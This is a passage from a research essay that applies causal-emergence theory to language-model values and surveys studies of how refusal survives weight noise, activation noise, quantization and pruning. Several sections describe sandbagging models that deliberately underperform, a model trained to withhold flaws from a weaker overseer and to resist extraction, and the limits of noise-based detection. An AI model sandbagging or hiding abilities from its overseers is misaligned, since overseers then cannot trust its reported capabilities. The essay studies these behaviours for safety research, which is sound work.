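The second probability is the chance of *e* when the system starts in one of the other states. Hoel averages both quantities over all transitions, adds the averages and subtracts 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. Causal emergence is the increase in this score when moving from the detailed states to the groups.

In the eight-state system, every state has a sufficiency of 1 for its effect. Necessity is lower. Suppose the system goes from state 3 to state 1. If it had not been in state 3, it would have been in one of seven other states, and six of those also lead to state 1. The necessity of state 3 is therefore 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, and the same is true of each of states 1 to 7. State 8 is fully necessary for its effect, because no other state leads there. The average necessity is

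7/8 × 1/7 + 1/8 × 1 = 1/4

and the score is 1 + 1/4 − 1 = 0.25. For the two groups, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, since only A leads to A and only B leads to B. The score rises from 0.25 to 1.

The score still rises to 1 with Aaronson's inherited probabilities, because each group is fully necessary for its effect and the average is therefore 1 whatever the weights. Hoel's alternative, entropy-based form of the score, which equals determinism minus degeneracy, does depend on the weights, but it increases with either choice of weights.

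| Measure | Eight states | Two groups, 1/2 each | Two groups, 7/8 and 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective information | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Sufficiency + necessity − 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Determinism − degeneracy | 0.18 | 1 | 0.54 |

The gain therefore no longer disappears under Aaronson's arithmetic, which supports Hoel's claim that the new theory does not need equal probabilities. But Aaronson's underlying point still holds. With inherited probabilities, the information stays at 0.54 bits, and the entropy-based score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 only because that information is divided by a smaller maximum, log₂ 2 = 1 instead of log₂ 8 = 3.

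In the other form of the score, grouping changes the alternatives. "Not in state 3" leaves six states that would have had the same effect, while "not in group A" leaves only B. Being in state 3 rather than state 4 made no difference to what happened next, but a person with the detailed description can see that too, because seven rows in the transition table are identical. Version 2.0 measures how much irrelevant detail a description contains, and it does not follow that the less detailed description has an additional power.

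The new score also detects emergence that EI misses. Take two groups of four states, where each state leads to any of the four in its own group with equal probability. EI is 1 bit for both the individual states and the groups, so there is no emergence under the original theory. Yet knowing the exact state doesn't help predict the next one any better than knowing the group. Under version 2.0, the score rises from 1/7 for the individual states to 1 for the groups.

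### Many levels at once

The original theory picked out one best level. Hoel came to think this was wrong because a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system, for example, all seem to matter. Version 2.0 therefore moves step by step from the detailed states to the broadest useful groups and measures how much each step raises the score.

In the eight-state system, a description with *k* groups has a sufficiency-and-necessity score of 2/*k*, however we group states 1 to 7, as long as we keep state 8 separate. Merging one state at a time raises the score from 2/8 to 2/7, 2/6 and so on up to 2/2. The first merger adds less than 0.04 of the total gain of 0.75, and the last adds 0.33. Hoel calls a system "top-heavy" if most of the gain comes from the broadest groups. He uses another entropy, which he calls *emergent complexity*, to measure how evenly the gains are spread.

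A single path leaves out most of the possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel consider all of them and credit a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping beneath it. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, including the fully detailed description. Jansma and Hoel report that only a small subset usually contributes. In the eight-state example, however, the subset is not very small, because all 876 ways of merging only states 1 to 7 score higher than every finer grouping beneath them. The grouping into A and B has the highest score. The method is therefore better at ranking levels than at identifying a single level where a system's causes are.

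The number of groupings grows so quickly with system size that Jansma and Hoel could examine all of them only for very small systems, so they used a shortcut for networks of 40 states. They also built systems in which exactly one coarse level contributes, which suggests that an engineer could in principle design a system to work at a chosen level.

They write that version 2.0 answers the earlier mathematical criticisms. Published criticism has so far concentrated on the original version. Liu and Zhang argue that a judgement of emergence always depends on how states are grouped and which property the grouping is supposed to improve. Once researchers fix both, the answer is objective, but the mathematics does not determine those choices. This argument applies to both versions. A claim that a network's values are causally emergent would have to specify which activations count as the same value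 and which measure of causal strength increases.

### Exclusion, proportionality and stability

Philosophers argued about this question long before anyone tried to calculate the answer. The best-known argument against higher-level causes is Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument*. To apply it to a language model, suppose that the model's caution depends entirely on its activations, and that the activations are enough to produce a refusal. Caution could be a second, separate cause of the same refusal, but it would be strange if every refusal had two complete causes. So either caution is identical to the activation pattern, or it does not cause anything.

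If the argument works, the same reasoning would apply to genes, prices and thermostats. In the original theory, Hoel reversed the argument, so that the level with the highest effective information excluded all the others, including the most detailed one. He later called this result counterintuitive, and version 2.0 of the theory divides causal responsibility among the levels.

Sharing causal credit does not refute Kim's premise that the detailed state is sufficient. In the eight-state system, state 3 has a sufficiency of 1. But Hoel denies that sufficiency is all there is to causation. He gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact arrangement of the particles in the room was sufficient for the reading but not necessary, because countless other arrangements would have produced it too. The temperature was both sufficient and necessary. Whether this answers Kim depends on what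 causation is. If a cause is whatever physically produces an effect, the particles alone caused the reading, but if it is whatever makes the difference to an effect, the temperature is the better candidate.

Stephen Yablo defended a version of the second view in 1992. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle being scarlet guaranteed the peck, but that is too specific to be the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Being coloured is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. Being red is *proportional* to the effect. The necessity score in version 2.0 captures half of this idea by penalizing causes that are too specific, and sufficiency captures the other half by penalizing those that are too general.

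Proportionality depends on how we describe the effect. A model's caution may be the proportional cause of its refusal, but to explain why the refusal began with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry", we would need much more detail about the activations. The argument therefore shows at most that values are the right causes of broad facts about conduct, which are the facts that a company choosing a model cares about.

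James Woodward adds a different test. On his account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, and some causal relations are better for explanation because they are more *stable*, meaning that they still hold when other conditions change. A relation has one important kind of stability if, when we set *X* to a value, *Y* responds the same way however the lower-level details realize that value. *X* is then a good place to intervene and a good thing to cite in an explanation, even if it has no powers beyond those of its details. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a stronger claim than Woodward needs. She argues that many large-scale things seem to depend materially on small-scale ones while being distinct from them and having causal power of their own.

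Woodward's idea is the most useful of these for studying language models because experiments can test it directly. Researchers can put a model into the same high-level state in several ways and check whether its behaviour changes the same way each time.

### The missing step from weights to causes

The theory of causal emergence describes how one system moves between states. In a language model, the states are activations, and the weights are the rule that determines how one set of activations leads to the next. Changing the weights replaces the rule, so the perturbed network is a different system with its own table of transitions. The theory as it stands therefore does not support the inference that if a model's values survive changes to its weights, those values must be doing the causing.

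The missing premise concerns an internal state that the two networks share. Write *z* for a high-level internal state, such as a strong representation of caution, and *b* for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The inference needs the following to be true:

- Researchers can identify *z* in both networks without relying on *b*.
- Setting *z* changes *b* in the same way in both networks, whichever detailed activations realize *z*.

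If this premise holds, the link from *z* to *b* is stable across changes to the weights, and *z* is a good candidate for the cause on Woodward's account. Without the premise, the survival of *b* is very weak evidence about its cause, because a backup circuit or a student network with fresh weights may produce the same behavior from a different internal state. For example, we can't identify what causes a model's refusals just from knowing that its refusal rate survives small random changes to its weights.

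Some experiments support part of the premise. The honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B still raised the model's honesty score after fine-tuning had changed both its weights and its behaviour. Setting *z* in the modified network therefore changed *b*. The experiment did not vary the detailed activations while holding *z* fixed, so they may also have mattered.

A defender of causal emergence could treat the weights themselves as the states, but this would not avoid the premise. Imagine eight perturbed copies of a model, seven of which still refuse a certain request. The exact weights of any one of these seven are sufficient for refusal but hardly necessary, while belonging to the group of seven is both. The score rises from 0.25 to 1 by the same arithmetic as before. But we formed the group by checking which copies refuse, so membership in it cannot explain why a copy refuses.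 We would have to group the copies some other way, such as by measuring their activations, which brings back the premise. We would also need to decide how probable each set of weights is, and those probabilities would differ between random noise, quantization and fine-tuning.

### Where a gain could come from

A single pass through a language model is normally deterministic, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Determinism is therefore already at its maximum of 1 at the most detailed level. Unless someone adds noise, a coarser description can improve on that level only by reducing degeneracy.

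Networks have plenty of degeneracy. A hidden unit that turns negative numbers into zero gives the same output for −1 and −100. Whole layers discard information too, because many differently worded requests call for the same answer. A state such as "this request is dangerous" could group thousands of activation patterns whose differences don't affect whether the model refuses. Those patterns would resemble states 1 to 7 in the example.

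The clearest source of noise is the random choice of words. Suppose a cautious model is equally likely to produce any of 100 wordings of a refusal. Its internal state then has a sufficiency of 0.01 for each wording but 1 for refusing. Hoel makes a similar point about neurons, where an incoming signal can guarantee that the cell fires but not that one exact exchange of ions occurs. Each chosen word also becomes part of the model's next input, so in a long conversation, a tendency that holds across all the wordings may predict the conversation's course much better than any forecast of exact text.

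Researchers sometimes add noise for a different reason. Activations behave like continuous numbers, and a deterministic function of continuous numbers can transmit infinite information. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) avoids this by treating a network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width is the network's typical prediction error. This noise is part of the researchers' model, not of the network's operation. If a coarse description scored better only because of that noise, the gain would reflect what the researchers don't know. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes in a system where every cause has a certain effect that no other cause produces, but he doubts that scientists study many such systems.

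Equal probabilities are also hard to defend for a network. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 possible states, and almost none of them would arise from readable text. If we give each state the same probability, the result mostly describes how the layer reacts to meaningless activity. Using the activations that occur on a range of realistic prompts would make more sense, and version 2.0 permits this.

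Even then, the two forms of the new score can disagree. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely activation patterns, half of which lead to a refusal. Each pattern is fully sufficient for the model's response, but its necessity is only about 0.5 because nearly half of the other patterns lead to the same response. The score based on sufficiency and necessity is therefore 0.5. If we split the patterns into two halves by their position along a caution direction, and 95 per cent of the upper half and 5 per cent of the lower half lead to refusals, sufficiency and necessity both average 0.905 and this score rises to 0.81. Yet the halves predict the response less well than the exact patterns do. The information they provide about the response falls from 1 bit to 0.71 bits, and the entropy-based score falls from 1 to 0.71 if we divide by the maximum for two possible responses.

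This example stretches the theory slightly, because Hoel defines the score for systems whose causes and effects are the same set of states. Even so, a higher score for the caution direction would mean that moving the model along that direction is a better way to change its response than swapping one exact pattern for another. It would not make the direction the better predictor, but someone who wants to alter a model's conduct may care more about how well an intervention works than about perfect prediction.

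### What researchers have measured

The most direct application of effective information to neural networks is still a study of very small networks. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) trained networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits. To make the calculation feasible, they shrank the images of digits to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only five of the ten digits. The hidden layers had five or six units.

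They set the activations of one layer at random, 10 million times, and measured how much information reached the next layer. Because the networks were deterministic, they replaced determinism with *sensitivity*, the sum of the information that each connection transmits on its own. Degeneracy was then the part of this sum that overlapping connections lose:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

EI changed most when the networks were learning fastest and stayed roughly flat once they began to overfit. When the team added redundant layers to the digit network, those layers' sensitivity and degeneracy hardly changed during training. With one common type of unit, the information carried by a single connection peaked at a moderate weight and then fell, because a very large weight pushes the output to its limit whatever the input is. Size alone can therefore be a misleading guide to which weights are important.

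However, the study did not test causal emergence, because Marrow and colleagues compared layers and stages of training but never compared individual activations with groups of them. The networks also had nothing resembling values. The method would be hard to scale to language models, whose layers are hundreds of times wider, because wider layers may need far more than 10 million random samples.

Other researchers use "causal emergence" for a different quantity, which they have applied to larger systems. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) refines this measure, which counts a high-level feature as emergent if its present state predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of the parts added together. According to Sas and colleagues, earlier work has applied the measure to the internal representations of machine-learning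 systems. But it easily misses emergence when parts are redundant. If three parts each carry the same one bit about a feature's future, the measure subtracts three bits instead of one. It is likely to have the same problem with language models, because they have backup components. Sas and colleagues correct for redundancy and test the correction on flocking, not on neural networks. Hoel objects that the measure relies on observed correlations and so does not measure causation.

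Interventions seem to matter for judging high-level explanations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 ways of scoring such explanations and found that only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones.

Nobody appears to have measured effective information or the version 2.0 scores for refusal, honesty, personality traits or broad misalignment in a language model. Hoel suggests that his theory could help with AI safety, but he has not yet tested it there. Existing steering experiments provide some of the data for such a test, because they check how far a direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal. To show causal emergence, researchers would have to calculate sufficiency and necessity for finer descriptions of the same network too, such as individual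 activations or small groups, and find that the direction scores higher.

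## What random noise does to a model's values

If a model's values depended on the exact size of each weight, small random changes to the weights should alter those values. Peng, Chen and colleagues tested this for refusal in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They took four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), added noise to the weights and gave each perturbed copy 80 harmful requests. They identified refusals by stock phrases in the replies.

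### The safety basin

The noise had the same relative size in every layer. For each layer *i*, with weights *θᵢ*, the team drew a random direction *dᵢ* and scaled it to the length of the weights themselves:

*θᵢ′* = *θᵢ* + *α* |*θᵢ*| *dᵢ* / |*dᵢ*|

With *α* = 0.1, for example, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length.

The models refused as often as before when their weights stayed close to the original, but beyond a certain distance their refusals disappeared almost all at once. Scores on ability tests, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals held steady a *safety basin*, because a graph of harmful answers against distance looks like a bowl with a flat bottom and steep sides. They found one in all four models and with other safety measures, and larger models had wider basins. Replies beyond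 the edge were still fluent, so the drop in refusals was not just a result of gibberish being counted as compliance.

Models that look alike in an ordinary test can also have different basins. Without noise, all four models answered fewer than 3 per cent of a larger set of 520 harmful requests. The team compared their basins using a score that is roughly the average share of requests a model still refuses across its perturbed copies. Llama 3 had the highest score and Vicuna the lowest.

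Further training can shrink the basin even when the training data is harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions. Its basin score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and the share of harmful requests it answered with no noise added rose from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, lowered the score to 48.8, while training on examples with middling gradients lowered it only to 65.5.

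### What a plateau with an edge implies

A model can suddenly stop refusing harmful requests even when noise weakens its internal signal gradually. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 1 along some internal direction, and that 80 plainly harmful requests score between 2.8 and 3.2. If noise gradually shrinks all the scores, the model refuses every request until they have fallen by 64 per cent, and refuses none by 69 per cent. Ability tests mix easy questions with hard ones, so the average declines more smoothly. Refusal rates alone cannot show whether the internal signal stayed constant while the model was still refusing everything or had been fading from the start.

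The plateau rules out the strict version of the weights view, in which refusal depends on exact weights. It fits a more moderate version, in which a tendency belongs to a whole class of similar weight settings, and researchers can measure the boundary of that class by locating the plateau's edge. On the behavioural view, the tendency to refuse is the same anywhere on the plateau and disappears beyond the edge. If the circuits view is right, the refusal direction should keep working up to the edge and fail there, which researchers could check by measuring it in the perturbed copies. Causal emergence also predicts a plateau, so the plateau alone does not favour it over the other views.

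### Random and directed changes

Surviving random noise is weak evidence that a tendency would survive a directed change, because the noise is spread over many directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, the typical cosine between a random direction and any chosen one is about 0.00001.

Suppose moving a model's weights by 1 per cent of their length in one specific direction removes its refusals. Random noise would have to be about 1,000 times as long as the weights to move them equally far in that direction, and much smaller noise would already destroy the model.

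Noise eventually stops the models refusing, so refusal probably depends on very many directions, or on general machinery that the noise also damages. If refusal depends on *k* directions, about √(*k*/*n*) of the noise's length falls within them, which is 10 per cent when *k* is 1 per cent of *n*.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in which a model's weights can change. The alignment direction is the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned version, and the harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. The model stayed safe over long distances along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe along the harmful one. The paper therefore describes the basin as narrow.

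They also conclude that moves perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous in general. This is too strong, because a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate fairly long random moves. The danger must come from particular perpendicular directions. Still, penalizing changes that departed from the alignment direction helped in training. Models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on partly harmful data gave harmful responses 4.1 per cent of the time on average with the penalty, compared with 21.5 per cent without it. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on the intended task.

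Small random changes to a model's weights disrupt behaviour that depends on fine detail. Some prompts get past a model's safeguards because someone has tuned them to that model. Peng and colleagues found that these prompts succeeded much less often after slight changes to the weights, even though ordinary refusals survived the same changes.

### Noise in the activations

Noise in the activations seems to affect safety more. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz added random noise to models' activations and found that harmful outputs rose by up to 27 per cent. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection. The models' step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact, so the noise had not simply disabled them.

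This looks like the opposite of the basin result, where refusal held steady while ability declined. But the two experiments put noise in different places, and the amounts are hard to compare. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of noise on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and had two classifiers judge the answers. The table gives activation noise as a percentage of the activations' normal spread.

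| Noise | Perplexity | Score on ordinary tasks | Harmful answers (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful answers (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weights, medium | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Weights, strong | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Activations, 8% | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Activations, 10% | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% |

Whether the location of the noise matters depends on how we match the amounts. Medium noise in the weights and 8 per cent noise in the activations damaged text prediction by similar amounts, and both classifiers flagged more harmful answers with activation noise. If we match by ordinary task scores instead, 8 per cent activation noise is comparable to strong weight noise, and the classifiers' results differ on which was worse. Location probably makes some difference, but these results don't show that activation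 noise is always more dangerous.

Liu and colleagues did not find a plateau for weight noise either. Their mildest noise raised harmful answers from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent by the HarmBench classifier. The choice of requests may explain much of this. Without noise, Llama 3 failed to refuse about 13 per cent of the HarmBench requests by a phrase count, but only 0.38 per cent of the 520 requests in the earlier study. HarmBench therefore seems to contain more requests that the model only just refuses, and a little noise could change its response to those. Peng and colleagues had also given Llama 3 the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which made models safer.

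The studies are compatible because a model can keep refusing blatantly harmful requests under noise that changes its response to less clear ones. A perturbation study that uses only blatant requests will therefore overstate how robust refusal is.

Liu and colleagues' results on further safety training agree only partly with those of Shahani and colleagues. Another 100 training steps reduced harmful answers both with and without noise. But when the HarmBench classifier was used, 10 per cent activation noise raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 15.0 before the training, so the model started from a safer level but was about as sensitive to noise. When Llama Guard classified the answers, the increase shrank from 29.0 to 20.3 points, which suggests some protection.

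The team then tried to make refusal robust to perturbation in general. Their method estimates how to change the weights by testing the model at two perturbed settings on either side of the current one:

*g* = [*L*(*θ* + *βv*) − *L*(*θ* − *βv*)] / (2*β*) × *v*

Here *L* is the loss on safety examples, *v* is a random direction and *β* sets the distance. If the loss is higher on the *+v* side, the update moves the weights towards *−v*. Because the method evaluates only perturbed copies, it favours weights for which nearby weights are also safe. The team applied it to the layers where noise and rounding, a more structured kind of noise, harmed safety most.

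The gains were modest. With strong weight noise, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.0 to 10.7 per cent by the HarmBench classifier, and with 10 per cent activation noise it fell from 21.1 to 19.9. The share of answers without a refusal rose slightly under strong weight noise, from 14.7 to 15.6 per cent. Performance without noise hardly changed, so a model's sensitivity to noise can be adjusted somewhat without changing its ordinary behaviour much.

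*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect both kinds of noise. If a model also changes its behaviour when it detects noise, a test that adds noise would measure that response as well as the damage the noise causes.

### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Researchers also use noise to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. In *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues suggested that the underperformance might be less stable than the ability, because the model has to do extra work to suppress or distort an answer it could otherwise give. Similarly, noise damaged the narrow form of misalignment more than the general one.

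The full study, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025), added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of several models and retested them. Honest models tended to get worse. Sandbagging models sometimes improved, depending on the particular noise. The team summarized the effect as an improvement ratio:

*ξ* = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

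A model that scores 30 per cent normally and 60 per cent with the most helpful noise has a ratio of 2.

Noise can produce a high ratio without revealing any ability. On a test with four options per question, a model that deliberately avoids the right answer might score 5 per cent. Noise that reduces the model to guessing would raise the score to 25 per cent, a ratio of 5. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 by luck, because it uses the best of several scores. Researchers therefore need to compare the improved score with the score expected from guessing, and the ratio with that of an honest model.

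*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* repeated the experiment with a small Qwen2.5 model and 350 school mathematics problems, whose numerical answers are hard to guess correctly. The model was instructed to underperform. Noise restored much of its accuracy in some of the ten random draws but not in others, and in some cases a little noise lowered the score before more of the same noise raised it. The model underperformed mainly by guessing without working through the problem. Its accuracy rose and fell with how often it showed its reasoning, so the noise seems to have worked largely by restoring its usual step-by-step reasoning.

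Fabien Roger got mixed results with activation noise in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*. When he told Qwen2.5-7B to answer like a toddler who can't count, noise greatly improved its arithmetic if it answered immediately, and helped moderately if it reasoned first. He also tried a *password-locked* model, trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Noise didn't help at the usual settings. When he made the model's choice of words more random, the best of 100 noise directions helped only slightly.

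Roger also ran a small test of honesty. Qwen tended to follow a misleading hint in a mathematics question and, when he asked why it had chosen its answer, usually didn't mention the hint. With noise, it mentioned the hint more often. It never mentioned a hint when there was none, so the noise probably wasn't just making it claim at random that it had used one. The test covers one kind of dishonest explanation in one model, so it provides little evidence about honesty as a value.

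### Harder tests

The least favourable evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team trained models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. After the game, the researchers tested weight noise on the two sandbagging models, both built from Llama-3.3-70B. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. In models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio had typically been about 2.

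The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's full ability. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task worked far better than noise and fully restored performance on that task. But it also improved some honest models, so it did not reliably identify the sandbagging ones.

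*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested whether activation noise could expose facts that three models were keeping secret. It used the most promising layer and amount of noise for each model, but the noisy replies did not significantly help an auditor discover them.

Switching off selected components recovers a model's hidden abilities more effectively than switching off components at random. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters the same questions under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to underperform. They recorded which attention heads varied together and sorted the heads into groups. When the models underperformed, heads became less connected to the rest of their group. Switching off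 the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden accuracy than switching off random sets of the same size did on average. This held for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. Switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points.

That result supports the circuits view, at least for underperformance caused by instructions. The weights were the same in both conditions, and a change in how components worked together helped locate the behaviour.

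### Is hiding an ability more fragile than having it?

The successes with noise show that a disposition to hide an ability can be more fragile than the ability. A model can solve more problems after random damage only if the damage leaves most of its mathematical skill in place and disrupts whatever was holding it back. The ability and the disposition to hide it must therefore depend at least partly on different features of the network.

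Most of the clear successes, however, involve models that were following an instruction to do badly. An instruction lasts for one conversation, and noise may make the model stop following it and return to its normal behaviour, which would show that obedience to a particular prompt is fragile. Underperformance that developers trained into the weights is closer to a lasting disposition, and noise usually disrupts it much less. The difference between the ratios of about 2 and 1.094 fits this explanation, although those experiments also used different models and tasks.

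Training can make concealment even more robust. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report software flaws that a weaker overseer could find and withhold those that the overseer would probably miss. The model still identified many of the withheld flaws in its private reasoning, so it had not lost the ability. The team then trained it to keep withholding them despite repeated questioning and further fine-tuning. On average, the final model resisted attempts to extract the answers much better than earlier models of this kind. Those attempts included adding noise to the weights, which the team had left out of the training.

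## What quantization and pruning for size do to values

Companies routinely quantize and prune models to save memory, whereas random noise is mainly a research tool. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, and pruning for size often deletes half the weights. Researchers have measured both refusal and the refusal direction in compressed models, so their results show whether a behaviour and the mechanism behind it survive together.

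### How rounding can undo training

A simple quantizer rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1)

*N* is the number of bits, and max|*w*| is the size of the largest weight in the block that shares the step. If the largest weight is 0.4, the step at 4 bits is 0.4/8 = 0.05. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318. Both values round to 0.30, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits the step is 0.4/128, or about 0.003, so the old value rounds to 0.3125 and the new one to 0.31875, and the change survives.

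Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used this arithmetic to explain why quantization can reverse unlearning. They trained models to forget the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles without losing their other abilities. The models kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, but had 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. A model fine-tuned without the novels did not score higher after quantization, so the unlearned models must have kept the knowledge in some form. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Unlearning uses very small updates to protect a model's other abilities. In three common benchmarks, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in ordinary training of Llama 3 8B.

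This explanation is incomplete, because rounding enlarges some small changes while it erases others. If a weight moves from 0.322 to 0.328, it crosses the boundary at 0.325 and its rounded value jumps from 0.30 to 0.35. If the weights lie evenly between boundaries, a shift of 0.006 crosses a boundary 12 per cent of the time and changes the rounded value by 0.05 when it does, so the average change is still 0.006. Rounding therefore concentrates the effect of the training in about an eighth of the weights, and it adds an error of up to 0.025 to every weight. Unlearning may fail mainly because the suppression it creates is too fragile to survive these errors. Researchers could test this by adding random noise of the same size instead of rounding. If the noise also restored the knowledge, fragility would be the better explanation.

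Those experiments measured knowledge, but quantization has also undone fine-tuning that changed what a model refuses to discuss. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss politically sensitive topics that the original avoided, and released the result as R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared 8-bit and 16-bit copies of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none. For example, the 16-bit copy described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests when asked about them, but the 8-bit copy declined to answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but deployed the quantized one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

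A forum post about the case, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that numerical error may have broken a brittle mechanism. A comment on the post proposes the rounding explanation instead. That explanation fits less well here, because the rounding step at 8 bits is a sixteenth of the step at 4 bits, and 8-bit rounding left unlearning almost intact.

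On either explanation, tendencies that came from light training late in a model's development are most at risk. R1-1776 had an older tendency to refuse, so quantization made it refuse more. Most chat models learned to refuse late, on top of a pretrained tendency to continue any text, so quantization should make them refuse less.

### Refusal can fall while quality holds

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this shortcut with 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The GGUF formats range from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. AWQ and GPTQ store weights in 4 bits and use a sample of text to limit the resulting error.

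In nine of the combinations, quality rose or fell by less than two points while refusal of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 percentage points. The table's quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
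| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Milder formats changed refusal much less. With GGUF at 4 bits or more, refusal changed by less than 3 points according to an AI judge, although one of the six 4-bit copies failed the study's overall safety check. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone does not determine how much refusal a model loses.

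It is hard to predict a model's safety from its quality. In each of Kadadekar's 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Copies that refused less also lost their stock opening phrases, and their refusal-like replies became longer and more varied. A score built from these changes flagged all nine cases, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same data.

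A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and all nine cases still held. Still, it is odd that a model gained eight points of quality from cruder weights. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran on different software from the GGUF copies, and any difference in how the programs formatted prompts could explain some of the change in both quality and refusal. The large drops in the Llama 1B copies therefore need replication on a single system.

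### The refusal direction after compression

Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. In every copy, its cosine similarity with the original model's refusal direction was above 0.97. This was true even of the copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, so preserving the direction did not guarantee that a model would keep refusing.

One reason may be that cosine similarity compares two directions but ignores how strongly the activations move along them. Quantization could shrink the scores of harmful requests until they fall below the model's threshold for refusing. The model would then stop refusing, even though the difference between the averages can still point the same way, with a cosine of 1. Later layers might also respond less to an unchanged signal. Kadadekar proposes measuring the strength of the signal next.

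A defender of the circuits view can reply that the tendency to refuse also includes the signal's strength and its connections to behaviour. But they then cannot use high cosine similarity as evidence that the tendency survived.

Pruning affects the direction differently. Wanda, a common method of pruning for size, gives each weight a score:

*S* = |*W*| × ‖*X*‖

Here *X* is the set of inputs that the weight receives on a sample of text, and ‖*X*‖ is their overall size. The method deletes the weights with the lowest scores, usually half of the total. The targeted pruning that Orgad and colleagues used has the opposite aim, since it deletes the weights that matter most to one behaviour.

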